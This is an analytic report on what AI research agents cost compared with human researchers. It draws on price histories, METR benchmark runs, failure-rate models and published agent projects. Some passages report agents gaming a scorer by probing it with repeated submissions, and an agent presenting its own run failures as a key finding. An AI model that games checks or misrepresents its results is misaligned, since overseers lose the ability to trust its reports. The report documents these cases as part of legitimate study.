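Even so, the older records give little reason to expect AI's fastest price declines to last. Some prices fell 1.6x to 2x a year for decades, but none of the examples here kept up a fivefold yearly decline for that long. Faster declines were also less steady. Farmer and Lafond found that a technology's typical yearly fluctuation was about three quarters of its average rate of improvement, both measured on a logarithmic scale. If the same ratio held for a price that fell tenfold a year on average, a 1.7x fall in one year and a 60x fall in another would both be fairly normal. A tenfold yearly fall is far outside their data, so this is only a rough indication, but it is a good reason not to read much into a single fast or slow year.

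### Cheaper units and bigger bills

When a price falls, buyers often use so much more that they spend more in total. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) reconstructs the price and use of artificial light in Britain. The last column below is total spending, which is price multiplied by use.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (in pounds of 2000) | Light used (billion lumen-hours) | Total spending |
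|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 18 | £0.14 billion |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 355 | £0.92 billion |
| 1900 | £250 | 10,500 | £2.6 billion |
| 1950 | £18 | 155,000 | £2.8 billion |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 775,000 | £1.9 billion |

Spending rose about 18-fold during the nineteenth century while the price fell 32-fold. Spending then leveled off, and by 2000 it was about a quarter lower than in 1900.

Growth in population and income explains some of the rise, so Fouquet and Pearson estimated the effect of price separately. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is above 1, a price cut raises total spending. Their estimates are about 1.2 in the early nineteenth century, 1.7 in the 1860s, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for most of the twentieth century. Cheap, bright light had let people work, study and socialize after dark, but once they had enough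 light for these things, further price cuts changed their habits less. Fouquet and Pearson caution that the elasticities may partly reflect their statistical method.

Demand for research agents is probably still at the early stage, since companies would like to do far more research than they can pay for. If so, companies will want to use more computing power in total on agents as agents get cheaper. If the stock of chips is fixed, each hour of chip time then becomes more valuable, and companies face a sharper trade-off between using it for agents and using it for experiments. The price of a token can therefore fall while the shortage of chips grows.

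Benefits grow more slowly than use. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States rose about a trillionfold between the middle of the twentieth century and 2005. Economic output rose far less, because people use computation for less valuable things as it gets cheaper. He also notes that the effect of cheaper computing on the whole economy depends on computers' share of its capital. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of that capital in 1945 and only 2.3% in 2000.

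When one part of a product gets cheaper, the other parts can also limit how far the total price falls. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218, but the Dell computer built around it cost $809, and Nordhaus doubts that the other parts were getting cheaper as fast. A research agent's tokens are like the processor, and experiments and checking may soon make up most of the total cost.

### Factories and electric motors

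A cheap new technology may have little effect until people reorganize their work around it. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When switching to electricity, many owners at first only replaced the engine with a large electric motor. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. Power companies began selling electricity in the 1880s, but American factory productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

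In a 1990 article summarized in AcaWiki's *The dynamo and the computer*, the economist Paul David used this history to address the puzzle of why companies' enormous investments in computers had produced little visible gain in productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, adds that productivity can seem to fall at first because companies are spending money and time on changes that have not yet raised output. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) uses a comparison with Britain to show that some features of American electrification were general and others were particular to the United States.

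Price also caused some of the delay. Electric lighting did not become cheaper than gas until the 1920s, more than 40 years after the first practical bulbs. Fouquet and Pearson explain that gas companies responded to the competition with a much more efficient lamp.

AI companies can probably reorganize much faster than factories did. Agents work with the same code and software tools as researchers, so companies don't have to replace a building full of machinery. The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research took only six months. Companies still have to decide who checks the agents' results and which experiments get chips, and poor choices could waste much of the benefit of cheap agents. But these choices seem more likely to cause delays of months than of decades.

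### Products that do research

The history of prices has a serious weakness as a guide to AI, because AI agents may do the research that makes them cheaper, which lamps and solar panels did not. Computers are a partial exception among earlier technologies, since engineers use them to design better chips. This may have contributed to the steep and unusually long decline in the cost of computing. But investment in computing also grew enormously, and the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s even though chip designers have had better computers than ever.

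A sudden increase in research would probably speed up the decline in prices, because improvements come from people's work, but past data cannot settle by how much. Read literally, Moore's law implies no effect, because it makes prices depend only on time. Nagy and colleagues could not separate the effect of time from that of output, because their data contained too few cases in which output departed from steady exponential growth. The same problem arises for research effort if it, too, has grown steadily. A software intelligence explosion would be a sharp break from such growth.

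A variant of Wright's law that replaces cumulative output with cumulative research effort can illustrate how agents might affect costs. Suppose a field has built up ten years' worth of research at its current rate, and cost falls by 20% each time this total doubles. Another year at the same rate lowers the cost by about 3%. If agents instead raise the yearly effort a hundredfold, the total grows 11-fold in the first year and the cost falls by a factor of 2.2. If effort then stays at the new level, the cost falls by a factor of only 1.2 in the second year and 1.1 in the third. The cost keeps falling quickly only if research effort keeps growing, which could happen if each improvement lets the same chips run more or better agents.

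## Benchmark runs that compare agents with people

Finding out whether an agent is cheaper than a person requires data on tasks that both have attempted, as well as token prices. METR has published tens of thousands of agent runs on about 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, along with a measurement or estimate of how long each task takes a skilled person. Two analyses of METR's results reach different conclusions about whether the best agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people they might replace.

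### Ord's hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord calculates what agents cost per hour of human work. He divides the cost of having a model attempt a task at its 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. If an attempt at a task that takes people two hours costs $20, the hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and costs both triple, but it rises if costs grow faster than horizons, making the newest agents less competitive with people even as they manage longer tasks.

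METR's standard results don't give this cost. METR tries to find a model's best performance, so it lets the model use tokens until more of them no longer help, sometimes going far past that point. Ord therefore used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots time horizon against spending. Each point on a model's curve shows the horizon the model would have if METR stopped every run at a given dollar limit and counted unfinished runs as failures.

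Ord's method has four steps:

1. Draw lines of constant hourly cost on the chart. Both axes are logarithmic, so these are straight lines with a slope of 1. The $10 line passes through a half-hour horizon at $5 and a two-hour horizon at $20.
2. Find the cheapest line that each model's curve touches. Ord calls the point of contact the "sweet spot", because the model's hourly cost is lowest there.
3. Find the "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that this cutoff is arbitrary, but it roughly matches the start of the plateau.
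4. Compare the hourly costs of different models at both points, to see whether models with longer horizons cost more.

Here are some figures for an invented model:

| Spending limit per task | Time horizon | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 minutes | $6 |
| $3 | 1 hour | $3 |
| $10 | 1 hour 30 minutes | $6.67 |
| $30 | 1 hour 40 minutes | $18 |

The model's hourly cost is lowest at the $3 limit. Raising the limit from $10 to $30 lengthens the horizon by only 11%, so the horizon levels off somewhere in that range, where the hourly cost is two to six times its lowest value.

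On METR's chart, a human software engineer costs at least $120 an hour, and the total rises nearly in proportion to task length, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. All the agents cost less than that per hour at their sweet spots, from about $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Their hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as the engineer, and failed half the time.

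Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that part of the growth in time horizons comes from unsustainable growth in spending, and that real-world use of agents will fall further behind METR's trend over time.

Ord also lists several weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and he compared them by eye, without fitting a trend or plotting cost against release date. Some curves turn upward at the end because the model did not give its answer until the last moment. The most serious weakness is that METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an older and very expensive model, so their true costs could be several times lower. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars also shows longer horizons with heavier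 use. But it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others, which supports Ord's suspicion that the cost estimates were too high.

### What successful runs cost

A critic of Ord's analysis used METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. The critic estimated each run's cost from its token count and divided it by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For each model, the critic took the median cost of successful runs on tasks about as long as the model's time horizon. For leading models, the median was roughly 3% of the human cost, or $3.60 for work that would take a $120-an-hour engineer one hour. The ratio did not trend upward as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

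The critic also tested whether progress depends on heavy spending. If it does, horizons should grow much more slowly when spending is capped at a small share of the human cost. The critic defined an affordable horizon as the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within the cap. For example, if a model completes 60% of tasks of some length, and 90% of those successes cost less than the cap, its chance is 54%. With no cap, affordable horizons doubled about every three months after 2024. With caps as low as 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 an hour at the engineer's rate, they still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months.

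The two analyses differ mainly because Ord divides a spending limit by the time horizon, and most runs cost much less than the limit. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. But on a chart like METR's, GPT-5 reaches a time horizon of that length only with a limit of $10 or more.

METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of every length. A success on an eight-hour task raises the whole curve, so it lengthens the 50% horizon even when that horizon is under two hours. Successes on long tasks are expensive, and they count only if the limit is high enough for the model to finish. In effect, Ord's method divides the cost of completing a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. The critic calculates that the method overstates the hourly cost of a typical success by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much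 could also produce an apparent trend where none exists.

### Testing the two estimates

Neither side had exact prices. Ord's upward trend relies heavily on o3 and GPT-5, the two models with borrowed prices. The critic repeated the calculation with other token prices, dividing the spending limit by the horizon, and got $5 to $59 an hour across models. The critic stopped at 95% of each model's full horizon, which makes these figures somewhat lower than Ord's, but all of them are below the engineer's $120. The finding that some agents cost as much as people therefore looks doubtful even if one accepts Ord's method.

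The critic's prices are rough as well. METR's data give only the total number of tokens in each run, so the critic assumed equal numbers of input and output tokens. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the critic used a reseller's price, which was twice Anthropic's. Overstating the cost of older models can hide a rise in the cost of later ones, but a twofold error in one model's price is too small to reverse the general result.

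Counting only successes is a bigger concern, because at any given task length, models probably succeed on the tasks that happen to be cheap for them. Failed attempts also cost money. Suppose a success costs $1.29, every failure uses up a $10 limit, and the model succeeds half the time. There is then one failure per success on average, so each completed task costs $11.29. That is almost nine times the cost of the success alone, but only 6% of the $180 that an engineer would cost if the task took an hour and a half. When the critic included failed runs, the ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which are expensive to run even when they fail, but there was still no upward trend across models.

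None of this shows what it would cost a model to complete the tasks it failed. The model might complete some of them with more spending, but may be unable to complete others at any price.

The critic's figures better indicate what a company pays for ordinary work near a model's horizon, while Ord's are closer to what it must be willing to risk on a single task to get everything the model can do. The amount at risk could matter in a takeoff if the first agents to match top researchers need very high spending limits.

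The cost of running agents can rise because they take on longer tasks or because they use more computation per hour of human work replaced. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that most of the progress in 2025 did not come from new models making better use of high spending on inference. It makes an exception for results such as the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably required far more inference relative to the human cost.

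METR's tasks limit both analyses. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are cleaner than most real work, since a program can score them and they don't involve other people. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. So if the cost ratio is 3% for passing an automatic test, it could be much higher for work a company would accept. Both analyses also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

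### Tasks longer than the time horizon

A low cost at the horizon doesn't mean that agents are cheap on longer work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success then halves with each added horizon length, just as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with each half-life:

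**probability of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)**

An agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One explanation is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

Longer tasks raise the cost per success because each attempt uses more tokens and a smaller share of attempts succeed. Suppose an attempt at a task one horizon long costs C, and the cost of an attempt grows in proportion to task length. At one horizon, half of attempts succeed, so a success costs 2C on average. At two horizons, each attempt costs 2C and one in four succeeds, so a success costs 8C. At four horizons, each attempt costs 4C and one in sixteen succeeds, so a success costs 64C. A person's cost only doubles from one horizon to two, and doubles again from two to four.

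The right-hand half of this table uses a milder curve, on which the failure rate is highest at the start of a task:

| Task length | Success, constant failure rate | Cost per success | Success, milder curve | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 horizon | 50% | 2C | 50% | 2C |
| 2 horizons | 25% | 8C | 35% | 5.7C |
| 4 horizons | 6% | 64C | 20% | 20C |
| 8 horizons | 0.4% | 2,048C | 9% | 89C |

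Suppose an attempt by the agent costs 3% as much as having a person do the same task, whatever the task's length. If the failure rate is constant, the agent is cheaper on tasks up to about five time horizons long. Making tokens ten times cheaper raises this limit only to about eight horizons, while doubling the time horizon doubles the limit in hours. On the milder curve, the same price cut raises the limit from about 15 horizons to about 35.

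*Agent Economics* (2026) applied the constant failure rate to an agent with a five-hour horizon and a job that takes a person 80 hours. The agent would need 65,536 attempts on average, at about $1,900 each, for a total of $124 million. A person at $150 an hour would cost $12,000. On the milder curve in the table, the agent would need about 39 attempts and cost roughly $74,000. That is still about six times the person's cost, but better models could plausibly close the gap within a few years.

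In practice, nobody would restart an 80-hour job tens of thousands of times. A company can divide a long job into shorter ones and check each part before going on. *Agent Economics* estimates that dividing a 24-hour job into four to eight parts would reduce the agent's cost from 4.3 times a person's to between one and two times. Each part needs instructions and some checking, which people may have to provide, and the agent can lose important context between parts. Some research is also hard to divide, such as working out why an unexpected result occurred.

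### Which curve fits agents better

The milder curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Hamilton (2026) fitted a standard curve of this kind, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Its formula for success is

**probability of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ time horizon)^k)**

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate declines with task length, so success falls more slowly beyond the horizon. The table above uses a *k* of 0.6. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly from 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but *k* was not clearly related to model size.

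In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind in response to these results, accepting that a constant failure rate was probably wrong and putting the typical value of *k* at around 0.6.

A milder curve also implies lower success rates for agents on short tasks. The constant-rate model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon, while a *k* of 0.6 predicts between a sixth and a seventh. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons, which falls between the two predictions.

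Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as the curve METR uses. The two curves are almost identical between 20% and 80% success but differ greatly outside that range. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. The data are too sparse to show which curve is right, so any estimate of the cost of near-perfect reliability is very uncertain.

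A falling curve doesn't necessarily mean that agents get more reliable as they work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate on each task is constant or rising. As tasks get longer, agents soon stop succeeding on the hard ones, so most of the remaining successes are on the easy ones.

Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in METR's data, an agent's runs of a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Tasks of the same length therefore differ a lot in how hard they are for agents.

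Zhao's analysis found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls over the course of a task. For the five strongest models in the earlier of METR's two data releases, the failure rate seemed to rise. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in the later release it depends on how METR obtained the human times. The apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

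Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can raise the cost of using agents. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length because it has a 90% chance on half of them and a 10% chance on the rest. Completing all of them would take an average of 1.1 attempts for each easy task and 10 for each hard one, or about 5.6 overall, compared with the two attempts per task implied by the average success rate. A company can avoid most of this expense by giving up after a failure or two and passing the task to a person, but people then have to do the hard tasks, which may limit how fast the research goes.

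### Gains from spending more on one task

A company can also try to get better results from a model it already has by spending more on each task, either letting the model reason for longer or running it many times and keeping the best attempt. A low cost ratio leaves room for this extra spending. If the model does a task at 3% of the human cost, the company can double its spending five times and still spend less than it would on a person.

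Returns on extra attempts often diminish quickly. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents' ability, quotes results for AlphaCode, an early programming model. AlphaCode's accuracy was close to zero with one attempt per problem, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Going from 1,000 attempts to a million roughly doubled the accuracy, so the average number of attempts per solved problem rose about 500-fold.

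On many benchmarks, each doubling of spending adds a roughly constant number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 50% to 70% takes four doublings, or 16 times the money. Whether the gain is worth paying for depends on the task. It may not be worth much on routine bug fixes, but a single correct answer to an important research problem could justify paying for thousands of attempts.

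Repeated attempts also require a cheap way to recognize a correct answer. METR cites Brown and colleagues, who found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as they increased the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic check, though, common methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts. There is a good automatic check for some parts of AI research, such as making a program faster without changing its output, but not for deciding whether an experiment has revealed something important.

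Spending more on an old model is seldom a full substitute for having a better one. METR quotes a finding by McFadyen and colleagues that newer models improve mainly by completing tasks that earlier ones could not, and doing so more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens for the same results.

### Agents and people on AI research tasks

METR's time-horizon tasks have a fixed endpoint, but much of AI research means improving something as far as possible. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that compares agents with human experts on AI research engineering, measures this kind of work. Agents scored higher than experts when both had small budgets but lower when both had large ones. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, showed the same pattern. Agents find the easy improvements quickly and then run out of ideas, while people keep making progress.

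METR (2026) used this pattern to define the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person at smaller budgets and less at larger ones. Unlike the estimates by Ord and his critic, the measure includes the cost of experiments.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record to calculate that people now need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

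METR then had six models work alone from a record set in March 2026. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips, and the longest runs cost more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons of between $600 and $3,300. The results for the best two depend heavily on what an improvement costs when people make it:

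| Model | Confirmed speedup | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | Horizon if 1% costs people $2,500 | Horizon if 1% costs people $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

METR's main estimate is that people would have achieved Opus 4.8's whole speedup for about $3,750, far less than the cost of Opus 4.8's run. The maintainer of the speedrun would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only for the contest's exact target. The maintainer praised one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

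Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by less than a third. METR thinks the agents ran experiments wastefully because they had constant access to so many chips. A better setup would lower the cost, but METR doubts it would raise the maximum speedup or greatly lengthen the expenditure horizon, because the agents' progress had already slowed. Human contributors spent little on chips, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

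These results may understate agents' abilities. The starting record already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find, and METR tested agents working alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. METR's human cost also leaves out much of the reading and background thinking behind each record, and including it would lengthen the agents' expenditure horizons. But the models' developers may have trained them on the speedrun, which would make them perform better here than on new problems.

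Even so, the speedrun is a reason not to generalize from the 3% cost ratio on METR's software tasks. Agents were cheap for those well-defined tasks, but in continuing research on NanoGPT they were good value for the first percent or so of progress and poor value after that.

### Costs of newer models

More capable models may already do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the NanoGPT test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends than Opus 4.8 and reaches similar performance with 26% fewer steps on average. Fewer dead ends could save more on experiments than on tokens. But to reach a longer expenditure horizon, agents mainly need to keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone.

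According to the cloud-services company DoiT, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task on its Intelligence Index of $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.03 for Opus 5 and $2.75 for Fable 5. These are costs per attempt, so Fable 5 would have to succeed about 2.6 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol to cost the same per success. The figures don't include the cost of having people do the same tasks, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of agent cost to human cost.

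## What completed projects have cost

A few organizations have published what they paid for research projects that agents completed largely on their own. Two of the projects were in AI research. Unlike most benchmark results, these reports also give some idea of how much work people did before, during and after the agents' part.

### Agents on an open problem in AI safety

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that had worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the supervisor was a small model and the student was a model eight times as large. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using only the small model's unreliable judgments. A method scores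 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if the student does as well as one trained on the correct answers.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents came up with ideas, trained models to test them, and shared their findings and code. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which Anthropic says covers model training as well as tokens.

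In a later study, Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour, about seven times the cost of an agent-hour here. But the agents worked far more hours, so the total costs were probably similar. If the two authors worked eight-hour days, their week came to 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at that rate, close to the agents' total. The agents therefore got much further for about the same money. Nobody knows what it would have cost people to reach 0.97, so the costs of reaching the same result can't be compared.

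People still did important parts of the work. The researchers built the test and gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and scored lower. The researchers also had to look for cheating. Agents could submit their answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some changed one answer at a time to learn from the score which version was right, which none of the researchers had predicted. The 0.97 is also somewhat inflated, because unlimited scoring let agents keep whatever happened to score well.

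The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. But when the team tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not applied the method well. The $18,000 project has so far produced a strong result on small models but no demonstrated improvement in training large ones.

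### Ten more problems, at $4 an hour

The later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and flattery. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was used to train a model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip, and a separate program scored the result on several safety benchmarks. Inference cost about $4 an hour per agent.

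That figure leaves out the chips used for training. Five agents working for 48 hours use $960 of inference. They tried roughly 150 methods per problem, which takes about 75 hours of chip time. At the $2.74 an hour customers paid in October for the older H100, this adds about $200. The real figure is probably higher, because the H200 is a better chip and scoring also takes chip time. A full run therefore cost at least about $1,200, roughly the cost of one researcher's eight-hour day.

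For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

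If inference for the agents in the first project cost about $4 an hour, as it did in the second, training made up around 80% of their $22 hourly bill. This is a guess, because the two projects used different models and methods, but it agrees with METR's NanoGPT runs, in which experiments made up 70% to 90% of most bills. If the guess is right, cheaper tokens alone would have saved little of the $18,000.

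Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to AI improving its own successor, having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not publish the cost, but each test involved training a frontier model, so the experiments probably cost far more than half an hour on one chip.

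### Two results in cryptography

Agents have also produced new research outside AI, at a much higher price. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found for about $100,000 each at list prices.

The first was on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. Several agents worked together for about 60 hours. One researcher, who was not an expert in this type of cryptography, gave occasional guidance, mostly about project management. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work needed to recover a key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

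At $150 an hour, $100,000 would pay a researcher for about four months. No one knows whether a person could have found the attack in that time, but experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it.

The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. At first Claude concluded there was nothing to find, and a researcher had to tell it to aim for something new and difficult. After about a week and a billion tokens of output, it had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

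Checking the AES attack took much longer than finding it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, checking the result and writing the paper. Specialists would probably have been faster. The HAWK attack was easier to check because a computer can carry it out and recover a key. Nobody can run the AES attack because it would require an impossibly large number of encrypted messages, so people had to check its reasoning.

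### The full cost of a project

The cost of tokens and failed attempts is only part of what such projects cost. A more complete formula is

**full cost = inference + experiments + (hours of human direction and checking × wage)**

As before, dividing by the success rate accounts for failures.

The table applies the formula to the AES attack, assuming 300 hours of human work at $150 an hour, and to a hypothetical AI research project with 100 hours of human work. Anthropic did not list the cost of the AES experiments separately.

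| | Inference | Experiments | People | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES attack | $100,000 | not listed | $45,000 | $145,000 |
| AES attack, inference ten times cheaper | $10,000 | not listed | $45,000 | $55,000 |
| AI research project | $5,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| AI research project, inference ten times cheaper | $500 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $35,500 |

If inference became ten times cheaper, the full cost of the AES attack would fall by a factor of only 2.6, and the full cost of the AI research project would fall by 11%. Another tenfold price cut would save only $9,000 more on the AES attack, because most of the remaining cost is wages.

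Companies can use cheap inference to reduce the other costs. Agents could spend longer planning so that they run fewer experiments, or write proofs in a form that a computer can check. The savings are uncertain and probably differ a lot between kinds of research.

Human checking also limits the speed of research. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who each spend 2,000 hours a year checking results, and each result takes 300 hours to check, as in the AES example. They could check about 670 results a year, however cheap the agents become. Anthropic predicts that academic cryptography will soon face this bottleneck.

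### Physics calculations for under $3

Some research calculations are now so cheap that checking the answer can easily cost more than producing it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs but got no hints, solved 49 of the 50 for a total of $116.

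The last column below adds a hypothetical cost for checking, which assumes an expert paid $150 an hour spends half an hour on every answer, right or wrong.

| Model | Correct answers (of 50) | Total bill | Inference per correct answer | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 | $79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 | $87 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 | $113 |
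| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 | $140 |

DeepSeek's model has the lowest cost per correct answer if checking is free, but the highest once the expert's checking time is included, because almost half of that time goes to wrong answers. When people have to check the work, a more reliable model can be worth a much higher price per token.

Agents are still much cheaper than experts here. An expert's day costs $1,200 at the same wage, so GPT-6 Astra's cost ratio is about 0.2% without checking, compared with 3% on METR's software tasks. With checking, it is still under 7%. But half an hour of checking may be too little. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, until they and the experts looked more closely and found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions.

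The experts had also done much of the research before the agents started. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" because they apply known techniques to extend an existing result. Many contributors changed the conditions of a problem they had solved in a recent paper. The $2.37 therefore covers only the calculation, which a physicist normally reaches after choosing a theory and a question worth asking. Chandra and colleagues find current agents poor at judging which problems are interesting.

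### Why people still have to check

Epoch AI has tested agents on less tidy tasks from its own staff, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But if an employee had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. A score of 65% doesn't mean the agent saves 65% of the labor, because someone has to read all the work to find the parts that are wrong.

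In a pilot experiment, a routine part of AI research, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A company that trusted this result could have used a lot of experiment compute following it up.

Newer models' work still needed checking. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although two of them led its index of general capability. This fits with OpenAI's experience that agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

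An automatic score can also miss problems. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, a method failed if it clearly damaged a model's general abilities. The winning methods all passed, but the models' scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop could have been noise, because the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anyone deciding whether to use one of these methods would want a more sensitive test first.

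Some research has no good automatic score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI safety research includes many such tasks, and that agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Checking such work may take nearly as long as doing it.

Some tasks can stop needing checks. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

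### What published bills leave out

Companies seldom publish the cost of failed projects, but failures can add a lot to the cost of each success. In the *AutoformBench* (2026) benchmark, nine models translated advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606, and 62% of that was spent on runs that failed. The 1,700 successful runs cost an average of $28 each, or $74 per success when the failed runs are included.

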